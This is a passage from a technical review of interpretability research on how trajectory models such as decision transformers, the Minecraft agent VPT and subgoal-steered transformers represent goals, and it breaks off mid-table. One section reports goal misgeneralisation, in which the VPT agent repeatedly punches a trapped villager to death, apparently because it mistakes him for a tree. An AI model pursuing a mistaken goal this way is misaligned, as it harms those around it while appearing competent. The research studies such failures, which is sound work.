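Bloom trained versions with zero, one or two layers and up to nine time steps of history. The version that most reliably performed well had one layer, two attention heads and no history, so its only inputs were the current return-to-go and the current view. Bloom removed layer normalisation and some other nonlinear steps so that the score for each action was roughly a sum of separate contributions from the embedded view, the two heads and the MLP.

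The model behaved differently at the three returns that were common in the recordings:

| Return-to-go | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.90 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

A model that has to lose a point could do so by walking into a wall, but this one apparently never did.

Bloom then ablated one component at a time. An agent with a return-to-go of −1 walked into the goal square from above when head 0 was ablated, and from the left when the MLP was ablated. Without head 1, an agent with a return-to-go of 0.90 walked into obstacles. The MLP otherwise mostly amplified the heads' output. Wall avoidance and the tendency to enter the goal came largely from the embedding of the view, which precedes both heads. Bloom and one commenter were surprised that the behaviours separated so cleanly, and Bloom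 saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models.

### How the view becomes a move

Minigrid, the software that runs the game, gives each kind of object and each colour a number. Bloom fed these numbers directly into the network instead of giving every object its own yes-or-no input, and the embedding of the view reflects this arbitrary numbering. A ball is object 6 and the goal is object 8, so the network treated a ball as three quarters of a goal.

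For the square directly in front of the agent, the trained embedding multiplied the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742. The sum is that square's contribution to the score for going forward minus the score for turning right:

$$0.27 \times \text{object} - 0.742 \times \text{colour}$$

| In front of the agent | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to "forward" over "right" |
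|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

With these two weights, the embedding detects walls strongly, favours goals weakly, and almost ignores obstacles. Because the object weight is positive, only the colour number distinguishes a wall from an object the agent should walk into. The overlap between balls and goals also affected training. Early versions learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the goal square as well, until Bloom made the final step of each recording more frequent in the training data. The table is a rough calculation, and other squares in the view also contribute. Bloom later reported broadly similar results with a better encoding.

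The embedding hardly reacts to obstacles, but at a positive return-to-go, head 1 stops the agent from walking into them. When the network chooses a move, each head divides its attention between the return-to-go and the view. The return-to-go token is the return-to-go multiplied by a learned vector, which points towards "forward" by about 1.13 for each unit of return. When the square ahead is empty, head 1 attends to the return-to-go and passes on some of this push. Anything in front of the agent shifts the head's attention to the view, so the push disappears and the head writes a signal against going forward, which grows with the object's number.

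The goal has an even higher object number than a ball, so the same head should also make the agent less likely to enter it. Presumably the 1.42 from the embedding outweighs this, but Bloom did not add up the contributions for that case.

Bloom summarised the model as a set of rules of the form (return-to-go, feature of the view) → action, such as "if the return-to-go is high and a ball is ahead, turn". On this reading, the network has no internal goal that it uses for planning. The ablations partly support this. A single internal variable for "keep away from the goal" should affect the agent whichever side it approaches from, but avoidance depended on head 0 when the agent approached from above and on the MLP when it approached from the left. Both could still depend on a shared earlier signal, and the obvious candidate is the return-to-go token in the input.

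The task also put little pressure on the network to learn anything more elaborate. The goal square never changed its position or colour, so walls, corners and the colour green could all serve as landmarks, and the balls moved at random, which limited the value of planning far ahead. Bloom called the work a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and had chosen training settings that favoured an interpretable model. The network's tendency to go round the board clockwise remained partly unexplained. Bloom thought that the PPO agent had happened to succeed by going clockwise and had therefore filled the recordings with clockwise runs.

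### MemoryDT and its one decision

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* examines Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, on a task that requires memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor beside either a key or a ball. At the other end are a key and a ball, one on each side. Going to the one that matches the first object earns a reward, while going to the other ends the run without one. The first object therefore determines the goal, but an agent that takes the direct route sees it only at the start.

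The demonstrator was a recurrent network trained with PPO until it solved the task reliably. Bloom recorded 24,000 episodes from it, a third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. At temperature 1 the agent samples actions from its own probabilities. Higher temperatures make the sampling more random, so at 5 it takes unlikely actions far more often, and the recordings contained many mistakes and some recoveries. MemoryDT, which has three layers with eight attention heads each, learned to predict these actions from about nine time steps of history.

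The trained model follows a fixed route. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and steps forward, with high confidence at every move. With a return-to-go of 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object. The only decision is the turn at the end, which Bloom tested by overriding the model's choice. When he turned the agent in the direction the model had scored lower, the model usually went forward anyway. A persistent aim of reaching the key should have made it turn back. The model seems to choose a direction and then follow a rule of stepping forward after a turn.

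The one exception occurred when the first object was a key, the key at the far end was on the agent's left and the return-to-go was about 0.9. In that case, the model did not strongly favour any action at the decision point. When it always took its highest-scoring action, it turned right twice, which brought the first object back into view, then turned right again and collected the reward. Information about the first object was probably still available to the model, because with a return-to-go of 0 it turned right, towards the wrong object, 88% of the time. Looking back resembles checking an instruction before acting on it, but MemoryDT imitates another agent and may have copied the habit. Bloom had not yet found the mechanism.

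To trace the instruction through the network, Bloom changed the first object from a key to a ball in the look-back situation. The left-minus-right score fell from −0.066, near indifference, to −8.275, a strong preference for right. Patching individual activations showed that the information moved directly from the first observation to the token from which the model predicts the turn. A similar experiment with the return-to-go was harder to interpret. The MLP in one layer restored 0.87 of the difference and the next MLP restored none, which Bloom found so odd that he suspected an error. The patches show that the turn depends on the remembered instruction, but not how the network combines it with the positions of the two objects.

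### An instruction feature, and decoys that fool it

A follow-up from October 2023, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, looked for the form in which the model stores the instruction. MemoryDT learns a separate vector for each possible fact about its view, such as "key at column 2, row 6", and represents an observation as the sum of the vectors for the facts that are true:

$$O_t=\sum_{i,j,c}\mathbf{1}[c\text{ is present at }(i,j)]\;e_{c,i,j}$$

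Here $i$ and $j$ give the position, $c$ is an object, a colour or a state such as "open", and $e_{c,i,j}$ is the learned vector. No single vector represents "the instruction is a key", because the agent sees the instruction at position (2,6) from the start, at (4,2) when it looks back and at (0,5) if it turns early. The network would have to learn from the recordings to treat these as the same information.

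The study applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors for keys and balls at the positions where the instruction can appear. The first direction separated keys from balls whatever their position, with keys on one side and balls at a similar distance on the other. The first two directions together accounted for 85% of the variation. A similar analysis of the two objects at the far end found one direction for their arrangement as seen from the start and another for their arrangement as seen from the end of the corridor. It found only a faint hint of a more general feature joining the two.

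If the first direction carries the instruction, misplaced objects should make the model act as if the instruction had changed. Suppose the instruction is a key at (2,6). Adding balls at (0,5) and (4,2) to the same first observation produces a scene that never occurs in the game, but the two balls should outweigh the key along the instruction direction. In most cases, the two decoys changed the left-right preference by 80–90% as much as swapping the instruction did, and by 92% in the best case. A single decoy sometimes had about half the effect and sometimes almost none. In one situation, a key at (0,5) alone had 43% of the effect of the two decoys together and a key at (4,2) alone had only 3%, although the theory predicts roughly equal effects.

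The decoys didn't move the observation as far along the instruction direction as a real swap did, which may explain the shortfall. Editing the observation's position along that direction, without adding any objects, produced nearly the same curves. The decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same recordings but with a different type of MLP, so the shared direction isn't specific to one training run.

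This is stronger evidence than anything from the Dynamic Obstacles model. Editing the instruction direction usually reversed the agent's turn, and the direction of the reversal depended on how the objects at the far end were arranged. An edit to a variable for "turn left" would push the agent the same way whichever side the key was on. The reversal failed for one of the two arrangements when the return-to-go was at its maximum, probably the arrangement that triggers the look back, where the correct first move is not simply left or right. The instruction direction therefore comes close to being a goal-like representation. But the test measured only the preference at a single turn, and the edited variable is in the input embedding, where changing it is similar to showing the agent another object. The game shows the agent the goal, so no one had to find it inside a computation.

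An agent trained on a task with several subgoals may not have an editable direction for them. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent trained directly by reinforcement learning. The best next action was usually clear from the agent's current observation and inventory. The study concluded that the agent did not represent the tested goals linearly. Steering with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals, and changing its weights worked better.

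### What the return-to-go can and cannot steer

Changing the return-to-go, a single input number, switched both of Bloom's models from success to failure, but in practice the number selected among a few kinds of behaviour and did not reliably control how well the agent did. When Bloom plotted the return requested from the Dynamic Obstacles model against the return obtained, the curve was S-shaped. The model was accurate at −1, at 0 and near 1, but a request for 0.3 produced a return closer to 0.8. To score 0.3 it would have had to reach the goal late, and the recordings contained few such runs. MemoryDT had not learned the relation between return and time taken either.

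In MemoryDT, the return-to-go also carried information about which demonstrator to imitate, because failed runs came mostly from the high-temperature agent. Setting it to 0 was therefore partly a request for random behavior. The model's predictions away from the usual route became much more spread out and included useless actions, such as dropping an object it wasn't carrying.

A deeper problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose recorded agents reach a fork and go left or right at random. The left path leads to a prize half the time, whatever they do next. The right path leads to four doors, and the prize is always behind the second, but the recorded agents open a door at random and so find it only a quarter of the time. The left path therefore produces twice as many successes as the right, and a model conditioned on success goes left two times in three. When the model goes right,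 it always opens the second door, because every successful run on that side did. It would do best by always going right, but it chooses at the fork as if it would later open doors at random, like the recorded agents.

A commenter on *On Goal-Models* noted more generally that implicit predictions about later choices heavily shape a decision transformer's actions. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, call this structural flaw "incoherence" and prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces it and improves the return. In the example, retraining the model on its own runs and conditioning it on success again raises the chance of going right from a third to a half. A second round raises it to two thirds. The return-to-go is therefore a poor substitute for a goal in the ordinary sense.

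### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) describes a much larger trajectory model, with no return-to-go, that plays Minecraft from the screen image using a virtual mouse and keyboard. Online videos of people playing don't record which keys they pressed, so the team first trained a separate network on about 2,000 hours of labelled play to guess the keys from the frames before and after each action. They then used that network to label about 70,000 hours of video. Behaviour cloning on those labels produced a model that could chop trees and occasionally craft something. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for experienced players.

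Their best agent then went through further cloning on videos of the game's opening minutes, followed by reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. It was rewarded for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and penalised for drifting too far from the cloned behaviour. It obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20% and the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward.

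In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a VPT agent of about 250 million parameters after this reinforcement learning. They describe only the initial cloning and the reinforcement learning, but the success rates they report (80%, 20% and 2%) match those of the agent trained in all three stages. Any goals the agent has could therefore come from the human players, the reward, or both.

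The agent's attention reaches back 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but making a diamond pickaxe takes it three to ten minutes. Jucys and colleagues asked how it keeps track of its progress over such a long task. Across all 64 attention heads, the agent always attended to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, including the moment a block of stone broke and the pop-up message after it had made a stone pickaxe. They suggest that the recent frames show what is happening now and the older ones indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached, though they call this interpretation speculative. When they cleared the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log and crafted nothing.

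Chen and colleagues had seen something similar in their Key-to-Door task, using a decision transformer modified to predict the return as well as the actions. It attended to the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door, and revised its prediction during the run. Both networks attend to events that affect success. This doesn't establish that either one encodes the outcome its actions are leading to, since a record of past events may be enough to choose the next move.

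Ablation revealed little more. *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023) had already found a head in VPT that encoded attacking, but removing it hardly affected the agent's performance. Jucys and colleagues set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, in every frame of a 15-second episode. Some of these ablations noticeably changed the probability of an attack, but only when the agent was uncertain. When a tree was directly in front of the agent, the probability was often above 99.99% and no ablation made a difference. They did not ablate outputs in combination, so they could have missed a mechanism spread over several heads.

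### The villager under the leaves

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend. Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT recognised trees by unreliable cues and looked for an example of this failure. They placed a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs, with invisible barriers to keep him in place. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched him to death, which took around 20 blows. It sometimes attacked villagers in ordinary villages too, but they ran away and it turned to something else.

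The agent seems to have treated the villager as a tree trunk. Other tests suggested that from a distance it looked more at a tree's foliage than at its trunk. Its behaviour is consistent both with pursuing the wrong goal ("hit brown things under leaves") and with pursuing the right goal with faulty recognition. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to find an internal variable for wood, or for the object the agent is trying to reach, and see what happened to it when the villager appeared. The study did not find such a variable. Allowing an attack only when the agent was at least 99% certain saved the villager, but the agent later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

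Individual episodes were also unreliable evidence of the agent's priorities. The researchers gave it an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward. It chose the tree the first time and the diamond the second. In another test they gave it enough logs for a crafting table, but it picked them up, dropped them and went to find trees. They saw this again only after over 500 further episodes, in most of which the agent used the logs sensibly.

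The researchers compared themselves to a biology laboratory with a single rat, and a study from 2026 supports their worry that findings from one agent may not apply to others. *MultiSTEVE-1s* provides 140 versions of VPT, all further trained to follow instructions with the same settings but different randomness. The versions were similarly capable on familiar tasks, but in one test with villagers, one version killed them less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Some training runs differed at the start by only a single bit in one weight, yet the resulting agents behaved almost as differently from one another as agents whose weights and data order were fully randomised. Several attention heads kept their known roles across versions, even though the behaviour that would reveal a goal varied. A circuit found in one agent may therefore not explain what a nearly identical agent does in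 an unfamiliar scene.

### Goals that were never hidden

None of the networks examined in these studies had to work out which of several goals an agent was pursuing. The Dynamic Obstacles agents all had the same target, and MemoryDT received its goal as an object in the first frame. VPT comes closest, because its original training data showed many players with different purposes, and Baker and colleagues note that cloning the players' behavior requires inferring intent from past frames alone. But the version that Jucys and colleagues examined had since been trained by reinforcement learning on one sequence of rewards for over 200,000 hours of game time. The cloned model, before any reinforcement learning, would be a better place to look for inferred goals.

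No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace a goal through a decision transformer's circuits. *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers* (2025) measured the overall geometry of embeddings, such as their size and how close to perpendicular they are to one another, and related it to performance in simulated walking tasks. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) compared attention patterns in two such tasks. An ordinary decision transformer spread its attention across the history, while a version that handled the return-to-go separately focused on recent steps, where most of the useful information should be. *DT-Circuits*, a 2026 toolkit by sadhumitha-s, offers path patching and automated circuit discovery for gridworld models but reports no findings about goals.

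Much of the recent causal work on imitators concerns vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of two such models, one in simulation and one on a physical robot arm, by editing their activations without further training. These models again receive their goal as input, and they can still act wrongly when the goal is readable from their activations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes to recover the link between the instruction and the scene with over 99% accuracy, and located the failure later, in the part of the network that produces the movement.

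## Probing and steering models that must infer a hidden goal

Testing whether a trajectory model can infer a goal requires recordings of agents that pursued different goals, without labels showing which goal each agent pursued. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, produced such recordings and trained networks to predict the agents' actions. They then tried to read the agents' goals from the networks' activations and to change the goals represented there. Their main aim was a faster method of reinforcement learning, but the analysis leading up to it is the most direct evidence so far that a trajectory model can contain a usable representation of a goal it had to infer.

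### Courses of coloured squares

In the first of two environments, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a seven-by-seven board with four walls and eight coloured squares. It must step on certain colours in a certain order, and stepping on a colour out of turn ends the run. The colours, the walls and the agent start in random places each time, so a memorised series of moves would not work. With the colours numbered from 0 to 7, the agents always visit them in the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. Each pair is a subgoal, and a recorded run consists of three subgoals, for example 0-1, then 4-5, then 2-3.

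In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does the same on a four-by-four board with four colours, each its own subgoal. Here the network sets the torque on the ant's eight joints instead of choosing a direction, so reaching a colour takes many actions.

In the recordings, only two of the other three subgoals ever follow a given subgoal. For example, an agent that has finished 0-1 goes on to 4-5 or 6-7 but never to 2-3. Kobayashi and colleagues reserved one longer task in each environment for testing, with six subgoals in the grid world and four for the ant. None of the moves between subgoals in these test tasks occur in the recordings.

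For the grid world, the team used dynamic programming, a standard exact method, instead of reinforcement learning to calculate the shortest routes, then recorded agents that followed them. For the ant, they trained an agent with PPO, but they marked every square with the direction of the shortest path and gave the agent extra reward for moving that way. The agent therefore had to learn to walk but not to find the route. Even so, it completed only 80% of the training tasks.

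The networks differed too. A six-layer transformer learned from the grid-world recordings, which showed calculated routes, and a Hawk recurrent network learned from recordings of the ant, which was controlled by a reinforcement-learning agent. The main steering result held in both environments, which suggests that the difference in networks isn't crucial, but the paper doesn't test a transformer that imitates an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

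For each recording, with observations $o$ and actions $a$, the training loss was

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ln p_\theta(a_t\mid o_{1:t})-\lambda\,\ln p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})\Big]$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is behaviour cloning. A positive $\lambda$ also penalises errors in predicting the next observation, which makes the training slightly more like GPT-2's, where the model learns to predict every token. The team used values of 0 and 0.01 in the grid world and 10 for the ant. The recordings contained no rewards or task descriptions.

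### Reading the subgoal from the activations

In the grid world, the team froze the trained transformer, ran it on recorded trajectories and fitted a linear probe to each layer. Each probe used the residual stream at a single time step to estimate the probability that the agent was pursuing each subgoal. The estimated probability of the true subgoal rose as the agent's moves supplied more evidence, which the Bayesian account of goal inference predicts.

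The probes' accuracy also depended on the layer. It was about 30% in the early layers, compared with 25% for guessing among the four pairs. It jumped to about 50% around the middle of the network and stayed high through most of the later layers.

An accuracy of 50% is modest. Some errors are unavoidable, because nobody could tell where an agent is going before it moves. But the first colour of a pair identifies the pair, so an ideal observer would be certain of the subgoal from when the agent stepped on that colour until it reached the second one, and should be right well over half the time across a whole run. The paper doesn't make this comparison. The transformer may lack the missing information, encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or leave it at earlier positions in the sequence and look it up when needed. Part of the probes' success could also come from the network merely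 recording which pair the agent last finished, since that alone narrows the next subgoal to two.

The team repeated the probing on networks saved after 16,000 to 256,000 training steps. At the output of the last layer, accuracy fell in networks trained for more than about 100,000 steps. These networks may still have represented the subgoal in earlier layers. Later positions in a transformer can use the intermediate layers at earlier positions, but only the prediction step uses the last layer's output. Training could therefore remove the subgoal from that output, leaving only the information needed for the current prediction, without making later predictions worse. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find that longer training generally made the subgoal easier to control.

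### Changing the subgoal

To change the subgoal, the team inserted a small module called a controller between two layers of the frozen network. At every time step, it changes the residual-stream vector $e$ according to

$$e\leftarrow e+U^{(g)}e$$

where $U^{(g)}$ is a matrix and there is one such matrix for each subgoal $g$. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, whereas here the added vector, $U^{(g)}e$, depends on what the stream already contains. For example, suppose the stream had only two numbers, the network's estimates that the agent is heading for red and for blue, and that they stood at (0.8, 0.2). A matrix that moves everything from red to blue is

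$$U=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Ue=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad e+Ue=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the stream were already at (0, 1), the same matrix would leave it unchanged, while adding the fixed vector (−0.8, 0.8) would move it to (−0.8, 1.8). The real controllers act on 256 numbers and may not work this neatly.

Kobayashi and colleagues kept the network's own weights fixed and trained each matrix $U^{(g)}$ so that the controlled network predicted the actions of agents pursuing $g$ as well as possible. This step did use subgoal labels. In the grid world each matrix had rank 16, so about 8,000 numbers are enough to specify it, compared with roughly 3 million weights in the transformer's layers.

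They then ran the network on the test tasks, switching on the controllers one after another in the required order. The agents completed the long, reordered courses at a high rate in both environments. Without controllers, the pretrained network completed a test task about once in a million attempts. This baseline is low partly because the network was not told which course to follow, and its training had steered it toward other orders. The result still shows that the network could carry out each subgoal in sequences that were absent from its training data.

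Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoal from there through the last layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a move, so a controller near the output would leave too few. A controller near the input may act too early, because later layers could still infer a different subgoal from the agent's past moves and overwrite the controller's change.

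The team also used the controllers' success in the grid world to measure how training choices affected the network's representation of subgoals. Moderate weight decay (a pressure towards smaller weights) helped, but too much did harm. Replacing some of the demonstrator's moves with random ones made little difference. Training the network partly to predict observations helped, and when this objective counted for very little, some networks learned no representation the controllers could use. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this failure is peculiar to their environment. If it is general, it would be a reason to expect weaker goal representations in the original decision transformer, which predicts only actions, than in a model that must also predict what happens next.

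### Finding the subgoals without labels

In the next experiment, the team replaced the labelled controllers with a "metacontroller", a module that had to discover the subgoals for itself while the base network stayed frozen. One part of it, the encoder, reads the network's activations over the whole run, including the future, and proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers at each time step. A gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on the past, determines how much of the current code the proposal replaces:

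$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

A decoder turns $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$ that acts on the residual stream. The encoder needs information about the future because an agent's first few steps may lead towards both red and green.

The metacontroller's loss combines the error in predicting actions with a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, on how far the proposed codes depart from a standard normal distribution. This penalty in effect discourages the encoder from passing on information. Although the loss contains no subgoal labels and no direct penalty for frequent switching, the trained gate stayed near 0 for most of the run and rose to about 1 when the agent turned to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between gate openings and subgoal changes as essentially perfect and show three example runs from each environment.

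The codes controlled the ant less reliably than the labelled controllers did. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour and inserted them into runs with different layouts. Inserting a "go to blue" code at time step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a move from colour 0 to colour 1, which never appeared in the training data, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. They consider these gains significant because the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts, but the ant still missed its target most of the time.

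To find out whether the subgoals came from the pretrained network or from the metacontroller, the team compared this arrangement, in which the base network was frozen, with one in which both kept learning together. They trained each version with many values of $\alpha$ and plotted the prediction error against the amount of information in the codes. With a frozen base network, the error fell sharply at one point with only slightly more information, and at that point the switches lined up with the subgoals. This pattern disappeared with co-training, and for most values of $\alpha$ the metacontroller switched only once, at the start of the run.

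One plausible reason is that the encoder reads the whole run in advance. If the base network can change, the encoder can describe the entire course in a single code and the base network can learn to decode it. A frozen network can't learn to do this, so the metacontroller has to work with the network's existing organisation. In the grid world, the co-trained network also started from random weights, so the comparison changed both the starting weights and whether the base network was frozen. For the ant, the co-trained version started from the pretrained weights and still lost the subgoal structure, which is stronger evidence that ordinary next-action training had organised the frozen network by subgoal. For each environment, the curves come from one pretrained network, chosen at random, with ten training runs for every value of $\alpha$.

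### Following a subgoal and choosing one

The labelled controllers come much closer to passing the test for a goal-like representation than the edits to MemoryDT do. Applying the same matrix at every step takes the agent to the right colours from many starting squares and around walls in many positions, which a variable for "turn left" could not do. In the grid world, each controller has to bring the agent to two colours in succession. The recordings also had the variety of goals and layouts that, in theory, should favour a variable for the destination over a tally of past moves.

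The main doubt about this evidence is that the controllers are themselves trained. A matrix optimised to make an agent go to blue might introduce a new signal that later layers happen to turn into the right moves, rather than alter the network's own estimate of the subgoal. A controller with about 8,000 numbers is too small to hold much of the skill of navigation, so most of that skill must come from the network. The improvement with longer pretraining and the failure of co-training also suggest that the controllers use something already in the network. But neither result shows that the controllers change the same variable that the probes read.

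A more decisive experiment would not use a trained controller. Researchers could copy the middle-layer activations from a run in which the agent was heading for one pair into a run with the same layout in which it was heading for another. Or they could swap two subgoals along the directions that the probe found. If the agent changed course and kept to the new one, that would show that the network uses the variable the probe decodes. Kobayashi and colleagues report neither test, and they distinguish between representing a belief about the subgoal and controlling it.

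The experiments also leave open how the network would choose a subgoal. In the test with labelled controllers, the researchers set the order and timing of the switches. In the paper's final experiment, a new policy was trained by reinforcement learning to select codes for the metacontroller, with a single reward for completing the whole course. It succeeded at a high rate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the network's actions failed to learn the task within a million episodes. However, the new policy chose the subgoals, and it was separate from the network that imitated the demonstrators. On its own, that network reproduced action sequences from its training data and did not explore new combinations of subgoals. The probes tested only for the current subgoal, so they give no evidence about whether the network represents the next one.

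### Tracking the state of the board

A network that moves toward blue from any square must also track its position. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had earlier looked for this kind of information in a trajectory model in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*. They used BabyAI, a gridworld in which an agent receives a written instruction such as "go to the grey key". The instruction supplied the goal, and they probed the model for the state of the environment.

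The researchers trained six-layer transformers on a million successful runs by BabyAI's standard bot. One model received the instruction, every past action and every layout up to the present. A "blindfolded" model received the same instruction and actions but only the first layout, so it had to infer its current position from those actions. Because this proved too hard to learn, the researchers also showed it the last layout before success in half of the training examples, but never during evaluation.

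The probes were two-layer classifiers, which can detect nonlinear encodings. They were trained to reconstruct the current board from the activations at a single action token. The table gives the results for the simpler level, a single room. The scores for the agent's position are the percentage of cases in which the probe picked the correct square out of 36. The other scores are mean average precision out of 100, averaged over object types or colours so that the many empty squares don't dominate.

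| Variable | Copying the first layout | Blindfolded, untrained | Blindfolded, trained | Blindfolded, trained without instructions | Full view, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 7.4 | 10.2 | 99.5 | 88.1 | 97.8 |
| Object types, whole board | 82.2 | 24.4 | 64.4 | 44.3 | 56.6 |
| Object colours, whole board | 80.1 | 19.7 | 67.4 | 21.4 | 48.5 |
| Object types near the agent | 39.8 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 62.0 | 84.4 |
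| Object colours near the agent | 23.2 | 31.8 | 75.1 | 40.9 | 83.4 |

The blindfolded model had evidently learned to track its position, since the same probe could hardly read the position from an untrained network. But the model did not keep an accurate map of the whole board. Assuming that nothing had moved since the first layout predicted the whole board better than the probe did, because most objects stay where they are. The advantage of training shows up near the agent, where the surroundings change with every move.

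Without instructions, the probe's score for the colours on the board fell almost to that of an untrained network. Colour matters to the agent's moves only when an instruction mentions it, so encoding colour does little to help a network that never receives instructions predict those moves. This fits the expectation that a trajectory model represents its surroundings to the extent that they help it predict actions. The goals in the training data therefore affect which facts about the world a probe can find.

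In a harder level with four rooms and lockable doors, the probe still identified the blindfolded agent's position 99.0% of the time, but it scored only 47.1 on nearby colours, compared with 71.9 for the model with the full view. Blindfolded models also completed tasks far more often than a random policy in both levels. But Yun and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe found to choose its moves.

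### Replications and related work in 2026

No independent team appears to have published a full replication of the subgoal experiments. The closest thing is an open-source reimplementation of the metacontroller, listed on PyPI as *metacontroller*. According to its documentation, which gives no figures, contributor Diego Calanzone reproduced the interpretable division of runs into segments in BabyAI, and the original coloured-squares environment is still being implemented.

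Research on vision-language-action models for robots has found a similar gap between reading a variable and changing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines linear probing and linear steering as separate properties, and allows the steering direction to depend on the robot's current state. The steering direction can also vary in the controllers of Kobayashi and colleagues, since $Ue$ changes with $e$. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that in one such model, words for directions changed the internal representations very little but had large effects on the actions.

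Some of these robot policies also behave as if they stored a route instead of a goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, researchers recorded the activations of a policy called π0.5 during one task and inserted them, step by step, while it faced another scene. The policy followed the path of the original task in 99.6% of episodes. In tests on a physical robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials the arm still repeated the recorded movement, closing on empty air or on the wrong block if one lay there. The researchers replaced activations close to the motor output, where one would expect to find specific movements, so the network could still represent a more general goal elsewhere. But the difference from the coloured squares also fits the theory. Kobayashi and colleagues moved the colours in every run, while each object in the robots'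 training data tended to appear in the same place, so a network could predict the demonstrations by learning the place.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer agent to sort shapes into four buckets under one of two rules. The agent must infer from feedback which rule applies, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket. The agent typically tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move. The researchers analysed the agent's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time.

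Most of the features that Tan and colleagues measured correspond to the chosen shape or bucket. They trained the autoencoder partly to reconstruct the agent's action scores, which would favor features of actions. They did not edit any feature to test whether the agent would switch rules. The agent first learned to imitate scripted moves, which mainly taught it to produce valid moves. Reinforcement learning then improved its use of feedback, so the result is weak evidence about what imitation alone produces.

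*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead trained models to infer agents' goals using additional labels for the agents' beliefs and desires. These labels improved accuracy even in a model with no separate internal variable for these mental states. Forcing the information through such a variable did not always improve accuracy, but it gave researchers a known place to intervene.

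## Transformers trained on correct paths through graphs and mazes

Researchers have studied how networks find a route to a goal separately from how they represent the goal, using small transformers that take a map, a starting point and a destination as input and predict a correct path one token at a time. The training data resemble trajectories, because each path lists successive positions on the way to a goal. But an exact algorithm produces every path, so the data contain none of the mistakes and detours found in recordings of reinforcement-learning agents. The transformers are mostly trained by next-token prediction, the method used for GPT-2.

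Because the goal is always given, it is more informative to ask whether the network works out later parts of the path before it outputs the first step.

### Climbing back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network on binary trees (each node has at most two children) with 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the edges in random order as pairs of tokens (parent, then child), followed by a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. There are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised the answers.

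The trained network works up the tree from the goal, which involves no choices because every node has only one parent. Searching down from the root would mean considering both children, then their children, and so on.

Suppose a small tree has the edges 9→4, 9→7, 4→2, 4→5, 7→1, 7→3 and 3→8, with 9 as the root and 8 as the goal. The correct path is 9, 7, 3, 8. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent into the position of its child, so the position of the 8 in "3→8" holds both numbers. The same head copies the goal into the last position of the input, where the network predicts the next node. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the following layers deduction heads. Each finds the edge leading to the node most recently copied into the last position, and copies that edge's parent there too.

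| Layer | What the head does at the last position | Nodes now stored there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal, 8 | 9, 8 |
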